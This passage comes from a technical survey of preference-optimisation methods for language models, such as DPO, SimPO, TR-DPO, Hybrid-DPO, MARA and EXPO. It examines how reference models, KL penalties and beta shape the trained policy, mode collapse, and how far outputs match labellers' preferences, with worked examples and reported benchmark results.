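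Trained models don't do this, because training stops long before they reach that point. Yuan and colleagues used learning rates between 5 × 10^−7 and 10^−6 for preference training, 20 to 40 times smaller than in their supervised stage. They made one pass through about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is fewer than 500 updates. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, a varied dataset, and the tendency of large language models to learn new material without forgetting the old. In ORPO, the supervised term also helps by keeping the preferred answers likely.

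The simplest reference-free loss worked best with a beta of 100, which is consistent with this explanation. With a beta this large, a pair's gradient weight falls below 0.01 once the policy's margin reaches 0.05, so training nearly stops on a pair as soon as the policy ranks it correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the extra entropy prevents the model from breaking down. The model trained with this loss gave answers about twice as long as those from DPO.

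Methods that drop the reference model are still regularised by their starting point and short training run. The strength of this regularisation depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the dataset, all of which developers also choose for other reasons. If a team doubles its data and changes nothing else, the policy can move twice as far from its starting point.

### When people have no preference

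A reference-free loss can also change behaviour that nobody complained about. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Each preference pair consists of two actions by the teacher, one chosen with extra information about its surroundings and one without. The action chosen with the information counts as preferred. Often the information makes no difference. Suppose the teacher then picks action 1 with a probability of 0.9 and action 2 with a probability of 0.1 in both cases. The two choices differ in 18 per cent of pairs, and the label favours action 1 in half of those and action 2 in the other half.

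The labels are evenly split, so the loss is lowest when the two actions have equal scores. In a reference-free loss, the score is the log-probability, so equal scores mean equal probabilities, and training moves the policy from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). In DPO, the score is the log of the density ratio, so equal scores mean the two actions have the same proportions as under the reference model. If the reference model's distribution is (0.9, 0.1), the policy stays there.

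SimPO's target margin does not help, because it applies equally in both directions and the minimum stays at (0.5, 0.5). ORPO's supervised term can help if the dataset includes pairs in which both actions were the same. In that case, 90 per cent of the preferred actions are action 1, and with a λ of 0.1 the policy ends at about (0.88, 0.12). But preference datasets normally leave out these pairs. Without them, half of the preferred actions are action 2, and the supervised term also pulls the policy towards (0.5, 0.5).

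This objection applies wherever people are indifferent, such as between two common ways to begin a reply. But Choi and colleagues describe the optimum of the preference term alone, and their full method also trains the small model to imitate the teacher directly. They kept the reference-free version because using the teacher as the reference gave worse results, and a frozen copy of the small model might make poor use of the extra information. DPO's default is better only when the reference model's behaviour is worth keeping.

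### A stronger reference model

If the reference model is too weak, a stronger one might help. Liu and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.6 and 34.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best win rate across several values of beta.

| Model in training | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
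|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the policy. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. With a reference model from a different family, Tulu 2 ended up worse than before training. The reference model and the policy do not need to share a vocabulary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 use different ones.

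The best beta with a suitable reference was 1, about 50 to 100 times larger than when the model served as its own reference. A beta this large keeps the policy close to the reference model, which scored 20.6 per cent, so the policy's score of 20.3 per cent is about what we would expect. Much of the gain may have come from copying the reference model's ranking of answers, and the preference pairs, which GPT-4 had scored, may have added little.

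A reference model can also have weaknesses that average scores don't show. Developers often distil a large model into a small one, by training the small model to imitate the large one, and then train the small model on preferences. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that preference training should come first, because distillation keeps common outputs and loses rare ones. Reverse KL then heavily penalises a desirable output that the reference model almost never produces. They add that DPO's gradient vanishes on such outputs, but that is true only later in training. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. If the reference model makes the preferred answer a trillion times less likely than the rejected one, and beta is 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.06 by the time the policy makes the two answers equally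 likely.

Cha and Cho first tested the idea on a mixture of bell curves, where they could remove modes one by one, and then on the SmolLM2 family of language models. Training on preferences before distillation gave higher rewards and less variation between runs. The result supports choosing a reference model with broad coverage, which isn't always the one with the highest benchmark score.

### Using the reference model to weight the data

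Pre-DPO, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2025, needs no outside model. Developers first train a policy with DPO or SimPO. They then go back to the initial model and train it with DPO, using the first policy as the reference.

The second run differs from ordinary DPO because the policy and the reference model no longer start out equal. The initial gradient weight of a pair is

σ(β × (reference model's margin − initial model's margin)).

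With a beta of 0.1, a pair whose margin rose by 10 in the first run starts with a weight of 0.73, and one whose margin fell by 10 starts with 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model could learn and less to those it could not, which may include mislabelled ones. It may also give too little weight to pairs that are correct but difficult. Pan and colleagues report that the method, which requires a second training run, improves on both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

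### Updating the reference model during training

TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues introduced in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), moves the reference model along with the policy. A hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves its parameters part of the way towards the policy's:

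new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

After a hard update the implicit rewards return to zero and every pair regains a weight of 0.5, so learning picks up again on pairs that had stopped contributing. The effect on the optimum is easy to work out if each round of training reaches it. The first round multiplies the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β). The second starts from the result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

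π_ref(y | x) × exp(k × r(x, y)/β),

which is the ordinary optimum with a beta of β/k. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, five rounds with a beta of 1 give C a probability of 0.974, exactly as one round with a beta of 0.2 would.

In principle, then, each hard update weakens the penalty, and if the number of updates is unlimited, nothing keeps the policy near the original model. In practice, training rounds stop well short of the optimum, and weakening the penalty gradually may be easier than training once with a tiny beta. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, TR-DPO beat DPO on all four models, by 1.4 to 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. It was slightly ahead of SimPO on the two Llama models and behind it on the two Mistral models. They tried only two betas for DPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain over DPO a better beta would have provided.

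### Several reference models at once

A policy kept close to a single reference model inherits that model's gaps and quirks. Developers with several good models might prefer to keep the policy close to all of them by penalising a weighted sum of the distances. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact optimum for each direction of KL. The reference models are π₁, π₂, …, and their weights w₁, w₂, … sum to one.

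Under reverse KL, the combined penalty is the average, over the policy's outputs, of

log π − (w₁ log π₁ + w₂ log π₂ + …).

The part in brackets is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. The several penalties therefore equal a single penalty towards that mean, rescaled to sum to one, plus a constant. The optimum is proportional to

π₁(y | x)^w₁ × π₂(y | x)^w₂ × … × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Under forward KL, a similar rearrangement gives a single penalty towards the ordinary weighted average, and the optimum is

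β × [w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …] / (λ(x) − r(x, y)).

The difference is large when the models assign very different probabilities to the same output. In the table, two equally weighted reference models assign similar probabilities to A, but each almost never produces one of the other outputs.

| Output | First model | Second model | Geometric mean (reverse KL) | Average (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
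| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

With several reference models, reverse KL lets any one of them nearly rule out an output by giving it a very low probability, or rule it out completely by giving it zero. Under forward KL, an output needs support from only one model. Reverse KL therefore suits developers who want to avoid each model's faults, while forward KL suits those who want to combine models with different skills, though it also combines their faults.

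Both versions fit into DPO. For reverse KL, the rescaling constant cancels, so the developer only has to replace the reference margin with the weighted average of the reference models' margins. An earlier proposal for using several reference models optimised a lower bound on the objective, which amounts to using a weighted harmonic mean of the models. The paper by Aminian and colleagues is purely theoretical, so it does not test whether the exact solution produces better models.

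### Merging the penalties to the initial and current models

Online reinforcement learning usually restrains the policy in two ways. A KL penalty holds it near the initial model, π₀, to prevent over-optimisation, and a limit on each update holds it near the current policy, π_t, to keep training stable. He and colleagues argue that the two restraints conflict as training goes on. The policy may move only where the two permitted regions overlap, and the overlap shrinks as π_t moves away from π₀. They propose a single objective with two reverse KL penalties:

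expected reward − β × [α KL(π || π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t)].

This is the case of two reference models under reverse KL, so it equals one penalty towards the geometric mean π₀^α × π_t^(1−α). The method He and colleagues build on it, Dual-regularised Advantage Regression (DAR), samples several answers from the current policy and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning. Each answer has the weight

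[π₀(y | x)/π_t(y | x)]^α × exp(A/β),

where A is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the answers to the same prompt. The first factor favours answers that the initial model would also have given, and the second favours good ones.

With a large language model supplying the rewards, DAR's answers beat the initial model's 92 per cent of the time on average across summarisation and helpful and harmless dialogue. GRPO was the next best method at 85 per cent, followed by online DPO at 84 per cent.

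He and colleagues attribute the gain to the merged penalty letting the policy explore beyond the initial model's support. Strictly, the policy cannot leave that support, because a geometric mean is zero wherever π₀ is zero. The merged penalty instead weakens the pull towards the initial model. Suppose rewards are fixed and every update reaches its optimum. The first update gives the ordinary optimum with a beta of β, and repeated updates approach the ordinary optimum with a beta of α × β. The penalty to the current model slows this convergence but does not change the final policy. With the settings for the three tasks, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the policy approaches the optimum with a beta of 0.005.

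Adding the second penalty to PPO raised its win rate over the initial model from 81 to 88 per cent on helpful dialogue. Part of this improvement could come from a weaker penalty on distance from the initial model. That penalty's weight was 0.03 in ordinary PPO but 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006, in the new version. He and colleagues tried no weight below 0.01 for ordinary PPO. A weaker penalty is less likely to explain DAR's lead over GRPO, for which they tried weights as low as 0.001.

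Their experiments also showed that rewards rose and answers became longer as α fell. At α = 0, which removes the initial model and corresponds to TR-DPO with a hard update at every step, the policy wrote needlessly long answers, and 8 per cent of them never reached an end marker. For online training at least, it was worth keeping a small penalty for moving away from the initial model.

He and colleagues also tested the effect of reversing the KL direction, though only for the penalty towards the current model. They replaced KL(π || π_t) with the forward KL, KL(π_t || π), in PPO and trained Qwen2-7B on helpful dialogue with three random seeds. Forward KL made the learning curves steadier but lowered the final reward. They conclude that pushing the new policy to cover everything the current policy does makes training too conservative.

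The formula they give for this version casts doubt on that conclusion. It subtracts a multiple of (π_t/π) log(π_t/π) from the reward of each answer, and PPO normally treats rewards as constants when it computes gradients. The reward therefore rises by 0.087 times the penalty's weight for an answer that has become 10 per cent more likely than under π_t, and falls by 0.117 times that weight for one that has become 10 per cent less likely. For small changes, this pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved, which is the opposite of what a penalty should do. The average of the term is the forward KL, but PPO does not follow the forward KL's gradient. If the code follows the formula, this error may explain the lower reward.

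### Using the reference model only when it agrees with the label

The arguments for keeping and for removing the reference model may each hold for different pairs. Yuan and colleagues start from this idea and call a reference model pessimistic on a pair when it gives the rejected answer the higher probability, so that its margin is negative. (This is unrelated to pessimism about uncertain rewards.) On these pairs, DPO's gradient shrinks while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, which they call premature satisfaction.

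Take a beta of 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The policy's margin is 2 above the reference model's, so DPO's gradient weight is σ(−2), or 0.119. Yet the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

−log σ(β × [policy's margin − max(0, reference model's margin)]).

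The weight in the example becomes σ(1), or 0.731. When the reference margin is positive, Hybrid-DPO is identical to DPO.

A beta of 1 exaggerates the problem for margins this small, since a beta of 0.1 would give the two weights as 0.45 and 0.52. But whole answers can have much larger margins. If the reference margin is −100 and the policy's is −50, even a beta of 0.1 gives DPO a weight of 0.007 and Hybrid-DPO a weight of 0.993.

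A stronger reference model does not remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues computed the margins of three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's training pairs. Even the strongest, which had already been trained with SimPO, ranked about 45 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of these may be harmless, because the count uses total log-probability while SimPO trains the average per token. A longer preferred answer can therefore count as misordered even if the model has learned the pair through SimPO.

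In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO under identical settings. The policy ordered 60.4 per cent of evaluation pairs correctly with Hybrid-DPO, compared with 55.9 per cent with DPO, and Hybrid-DPO's answers won 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO's. Their main results, shown here as length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, look more impressive.

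| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

In these runs, however, Hybrid-DPO also used a SimPO-trained model as its reference and added a constant margin of 10. Its win rate, averaged over the two Llama models and over results with and without the length correction, was 41.0 per cent, compared with 32.1 for DPO. Removing these two additions lowered its average by 4.2 points to 36.8. SimPO averaged 36.5 and TR-DPO 37.9. Clipping the reference margin by itself therefore beats plain DPO, but is about as good as removing the reference model or updating it.

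Hybrid-DPO also loses part of the benefit of a reference model. When labels on the pair of actions in the earlier example are evenly split, it uses the reference margin of log 9 for labels that favour action 1 and a margin of zero for labels that favour action 2. The loss is lowest at (0.75, 0.25), halfway between the two other results on a log scale. No single reference model could have both margins, because reversing a pair only changes the sign of its margin. The derivation that links DPO to a penalised objective therefore no longer applies.

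Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in Hybrid-DPO. A negative reference margin sometimes means that the label is wrong and the reference model is right. DPO's gradient on such a pair starts to shrink as soon as the policy moves towards the label, whereas Hybrid-DPO keeps training on it until the policy has learned the mistake.

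## Is the regularised optimum the right target?

Even with unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent any distribution, a penalised policy reflects the reference model and the size of beta as well as people's preferences. Whether that is a fault depends on what a model should do when people disagree and how much the reference model should be trusted.

### The odds rule

Under reverse KL, the optimal probability of an output is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). If we divide one output's probability by another's, Z(x) cancels:

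π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

The policy's odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are the reference odds times the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer y₁, so the second factor is the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β.

Suppose the reference model favours B over A by nine to one. The policy will favour A only if A's reward exceeds B's by more than β log 9, or about 2.2β. With β = 1, this means A must be preferred to B in more than 90 per cent of comparisons, while with β = 0.1, 56 per cent is enough.

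Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, and 60 per cent of labellers prefer A. The odds that a labeller prefers A are 1.5. With a beta of 0.1, the odds that the policy produces A rather than B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it chooses A about 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the policy chooses A over B when 60 per cent of labellers prefer A.

| Beta | Neutral reference | Reference favours B by 9 to 1 |
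|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A large beta preserves the reference model's preference between the two responses, and a small one exaggerates the majority's preference. In the right-hand column, a beta of 0.156 would give exactly 60 per cent, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different beta.

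### Preference collapse and the matching regulariser

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to both effects. They want the policy's probabilities to match the labellers' preferences, and they show that the usual penalty prevents this even when the reward is exactly right. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, and the policy does the same even though some people prefer that answer. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for what happens without a KL penalty, but Xiao and colleagues mainly object to the penalty itself.

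Switching to another f-divergence does not help. Xiao and colleagues' formula for the general case omits the multiplier λ(x), but their conclusion still holds when it is included. In f-DPO, two outputs with equal rewards have equal density ratios, so the odds between them are the same as under the reference model, whatever the divergence.

To find a regulariser that does match preferences, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R(π) to the reward of each output and work backwards. At the maximum, every output must satisfy

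r + R(π) + π R′(π) = a constant.

The policy they want is proportional to exp(r), which makes r equal to log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + a constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π), so integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants don't affect the best policy, because C₂/π, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the same for every policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. The objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy, and a 60:40 preference gives a 60:40 policy.

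This is also the optimum of the simplest reference-free loss with a beta of 1, and it has the same weakness of leaving some probability for every meaningless string. Xiao and colleagues found that this matters in practice. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token it writes. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of about 7 after ordinary RLHF. After training with the matching regulariser, its perplexity was 2,344 and its text was unreadable.

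The proposed solution reintroduces the reference model to define which outputs count as sensible. Outputs with a reference probability above a threshold α get the entropy term, and the rest get the usual reverse KL penalty with a beta of 1. In the experiments, α was between 0.1 and 0.5. No 100-token answer has a probability close to that, so the threshold must have applied to single tokens. In that case, an answer still loses probability for each rarer token it contains, and the guarantee of exact matching does not hold for whole answers.

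Xiao and colleagues tested this version with PPO on helpful and harmless dialogue. They sampled two answers to each prompt and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's preference. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with a beta of 1, the case their theory covers.

| Method | Mismatch with preferences | Perplexity | Length | Entropy |
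|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 |

The mismatch fell by up to 29 per cent but remained large. The answers more than doubled in length, and their entropy fell even though the method rewards entropy. The measure of mismatch is also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues observe that the reference model nearly always gives one of two sampled answers a much higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer answers have lower probabilities, so part of the mismatch may have nothing to do with opinion.

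### Should a model reproduce a split of opinion?

Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions of opinion or taste. Matching would be harmful for questions with a right answer. If 90 per cent of labellers recognise the correct answer, a matching policy gives the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. With a neutral reference and a beta of 0.1, the ordinary optimum gives the wrong answer about three times in ten billion. The sharpening that suppresses a minority view also suppresses labelling mistakes, and the comparisons alone don't show whether a minority vote is a difference of opinion or a mistake.

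Matching the split in users' preferences is not clearly right even for matters of taste. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60 per cent of users like coffee while 40 per cent like tea. A model that always suggests coffee satisfies 60 per cent of them. A model that suggests coffee 60 per cent of the time and tea the rest satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Asking each user what they like would be better than either.

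The argument for matching is stronger when somebody uses the model to learn about a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90:10 split in preferences would justify a different menu from a 20:80 split. Even then, a 60:40 result can mean that 60 per cent of people always prefer A, or that everybody is undecided and leans slightly towards A. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that rankings of three or more answers can identify such hidden groups but pairwise comparisons cannot.

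### Is the strength of the penalty to blame?

Wang and colleagues blamed reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour for the loss of variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, uses the odds rule to argue that beta and the scale of the rewards matter more than the direction of KL. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a beta of 0.001, which they describe as common, makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so a policy that collapses in this case is the correct solution to the regularised objective.

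When the two outputs have different rewards and different reference probabilities, they become equally likely at

β = (r₂ − r₁) / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this formula on a simulated policy with 100 possible outputs. One of two good outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. The other had a reward of 1 but a lower log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy's most likely output will change at a beta of 0.132, and it changed between betas of 0.15 and 0.10.

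When two responses have equal rewards, as correct answers to a mathematics problem do, beta has no effect on their relative odds. *SAGE* (2026) objects that, in reasoning too, a rare but correct line of argument gains probability only in proportion to the probability it started with.

Forward KL has a different optimum, but we can express the difference as a change of reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward KL penalty with reward r has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty with reward −β log(λ(x) − r), apart from a constant. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a beta of 0.2, the two gaps of 1 become gaps of 0.14 and 0.76. The transformation preserves the order of the outputs but makes top rewards stand out more. This supports the view that the reward's scale and the penalty's direction are partly interchangeable. However, no single rescaling works for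 all prompts, because λ(x) depends on every output for the prompt.

GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, training with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL to any fixed target. The mass-covering behaviour that textbooks associate with forward KL is therefore not guaranteed.

Others still blame the direction of the KL divergence. Li and colleagues call the choice of divergence a neglected key to the problem, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes forward KL to a target distribution as the ideal remedy. Its practical method samples a group of answers and trains the policy's relative probabilities towards a target that gives every answer in the group some probability. It uses squared error for this because forward KL was less stable. Since the method changes both the training objective and the target, which is more varied, its success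 would not show which change mattered.

Like Korbak and colleagues, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to maximising expected reward. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. The average of this scaled reward, like that of C₂/π in the matching derivation, is the same for every policy that gives all outcomes some probability. The method must therefore treat the scaled rewards as fixed at each training step, which pushes the policy towards probabilities proportional to reward.

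### Giving rare good answers a bonus

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely. The developer sets a threshold for a good output and picks as an anchor, z, the good output with the highest reference probability. Every good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

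The second term cancels the anchor's advantage in reference probability. Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A and C are correct and have a reward of 1, while B is wrong and has a reward of 0. With a beta of 0.2, the ordinary optimum is (0.83, 0.004, 0.17), and A is five times as likely as C at any beta. With A as the anchor, MARA raises C's reward by 0.2 × log 5, or 0.32, and the optimum becomes (0.499, 0.003, 0.499).

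The bonus comes from the reverse KL odds rule. It is too large for forward KL, where the optimum in this example would be (0.28, 0.06, 0.66). Giving C the anchor's reference probability, instead of adding the bonus, would equalise the two under either penalty.

In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2" in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often, and rewards were as high as with the ordinary penalty.

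This result is better evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. Because the two answers had equal rewards, the ordinary optimum would have kept the odds between them the same as in the reference model. Most runs collapsed to "1", which the starting model favoured, but not all did, and a collapse to "2" reverses those odds. Something in training must have pushed the policy away from the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one possible reason. If the network cannot represent the ideal policy, the easiest way to avoid invalid outputs may be to concentrate on a few valid ones, and a small beta encourages this.

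GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning methods. The test reward comes from a reward model not used in training. The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward, 0.25 for distinct answers and 0.009 for semantic diversity.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
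| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA raised the test reward, but only the forward KL version clearly increased the number of distinct answers, and neither version increased semantic diversity. In a third experiment, on drug design, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with similar diversity in their overall structure. These experiments all used online reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well the idea would work in DPO.

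MARA also removes the reference model's protection against errors in the reward. If a learned reward wrongly scores a string above the threshold, the optimal policy produces that string as often as it produces the anchor, even if the reference model gives the string a probability of one in a trillion.

### Interpolating between the reference and the ideal

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, examine the same bias by considering how the optimum changes with beta. They define the ideal policy as the one whose odds between any two outputs equal the labellers' odds, which is Xiao and colleagues' matching policy. They think a good loss should give the reference model when beta is very large, the ideal policy when beta is close to zero, and something in between otherwise. DPO meets the first condition but not the second, because as beta shrinks its optimum approaches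 a policy that always gives the single best answer.

In their example, the ideal policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the reference model is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The odds rule gives the following optimal policies for DPO.

| Beta | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With a beta of 1, DPO comes close to the ideal policy, but only because this reference model is nearly neutral. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family, which includes DPO and f-DPO, reaches the ideal policy as beta approaches zero.

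They also prove that these losses cannot keep the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference model is already ideal while improving it on others. If labellers and the reference model both favour response A by 60 to 40, DPO multiplies the two sets of odds, so the policy favours A by 69 to 31 even with a beta of 1. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian terms, DPO treats the labels as new evidence, so it counts the same preference twice.

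Hu and colleagues propose two losses, which they call EXPO. The first adds two terms:

−log[π(y_w | x) / (π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x))] + β × KL(π_ref || π).

The first loss has two terms. One is the reference-free loss with its own beta fixed at 1, which is lowest when the policy's odds match the labellers'. The other is a forward KL penalty, which can be estimated during training from the reference model's answers. If the labellers and the reference model agree, the same policy minimises both terms. The second loss trains the share of a pair's probability that the policy gives each answer towards a weighted average of the reference model's share and the labellers'. If the reference model has a weight of 0.2 and gives answer A 10 per cent, and 60 per cent of labellers prefer A, the target for A is 50 per cent.

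In the three-output simulation with a tiny beta, EXPO converged to the ideal policy, whereas DPO and a Jensen–Shannon version of f-DPO always chose A. On helpful and harmless dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, the proportion of unique two-word sequences was 0.33 to 0.35 for EXPO and 0.29 for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the second loss had a length-corrected win rate of 20.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7 per cent for DPO, but the uncorrected rate was 14.6 per cent for both. These gains are modest and come from one setting per method. Hu and colleagues also accept that whether their ideal is right may depend on the application.

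### A tilt that survives debiasing

Sometimes the labellers' shared preference is itself the problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, consider labellers who favour an attribute that has nothing to do with quality, such as a signature that suggests the writer's gender. They give labeller k a bias θ_k towards answers with the attribute and change the DPO loss to

−log σ(difference in implicit rewards + θ_k × (δ_w − δ_l)),

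where δ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without. Training learns the biases along with the policy. If a labeller with a bias of 1 picks the answer with the attribute, the pair's initial gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27, because bias already explains part of the choice. If the labeller picks the other answer, the weight rises to 0.73.

The votes show how much more biased one labeller is than another, but not how biased they all are. Raising every θ by the same amount and lowering the reward for the attribute to compensate leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so the votes cannot distinguish a bias that every labeller shares from a real difference in quality.

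Someone therefore has to choose how common the attribute should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate. If the reference model signs with a man's name 80 per cent of the time, a perfectly debiased policy does too, because the odds rule preserves odds of four to one when rewards are equal. A developer can instead set a target, such as 50 per cent, and search for the offset that achieves it. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of rate a normative decision that cannot be derived from the labels.

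They tested BA-DPO on UltraFeedback answers with added signatures, using 60 simulated labellers whose average bias was about 1, enough to make 73 per cent of them prefer the favoured signature when two answers are otherwise equal. DPO raised the favoured signature's probability from 0.5 to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 per cent of that increase. With 227 real labellers, some of whom favoured long answers, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO added. The correct amount to remove is less clear here, because a longer answer may actually be better.

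### What the reference model knows

Defenders of the penalty reply that the reference model holds knowledge that comparisons lack. Labellers compare a few answers, nearly all of which make sense, so their votes contain little information about grammar or about the vast number of strings that nobody would write. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats the reference model's ranking as worth keeping. Its ideal policy removes invalid outputs and leaves the odds between valid ones unchanged.

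Matching gives an answer more total probability when there are more ways to word it, and the reference model also helps with this problem. Suppose there are three ways to suggest coffee and nine ways to suggest tea, and 60 per cent of labellers prefer any coffee answer to any tea answer. The matching policy gives each coffee sentence 1.5 times the probability of each tea sentence, so it suggests tea 67 per cent of the time. If the reference model suggests each drink half the time, however its wording varies, then with a reverse KL penalty and a beta of 1 the policy suggests coffee exactly 60 per cent of the time. MARA has the same problem as matching, because it makes all sentences above the threshold equally likely.

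A KL penalty is also compatible with an unbiased target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reward is β log(p/π_ref), where p is any desired distribution that the reference model covers, the regularised optimum is exactly p. The bias comes from combining a reward that already describes the whole preference with a reference model that also gives some responses higher probability than others.

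But making this correction for every output cancels the reference model. In DPO, this gives the reference-free loss with a beta of 1, which produces meaningless strings. A useful correction has to remove the reference model's bias towards certain opinions while keeping its information about language, and the same probabilities encode both. Xiao and colleagues' threshold separates common outputs from rare ones, so it can misclassify a sensible minority view as nonsense if the reference model rarely generates it.

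## Does the penalty restrain the model that is actually trained?

DPO reaches the regularised optimum only with unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent any distribution. Real training minimises a loss on a finite set of pairs, and the penalty is not a term in that loss. It affects the loss only through beta and the reference model's margin. How well these keep the policy close to the reference model depends on the labels, where the answers came from and what the network can represent.

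### When one output always wins

Suppose A and B are the only outputs, the reference model produces each half the time, and every labeller prefers A. Let h be the policy's margin minus the reference model's. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(βh),

which keeps falling as h grows, whatever positive value beta has. The loss has no minimum. It approaches zero only as h goes to infinity, where the policy never produces B.

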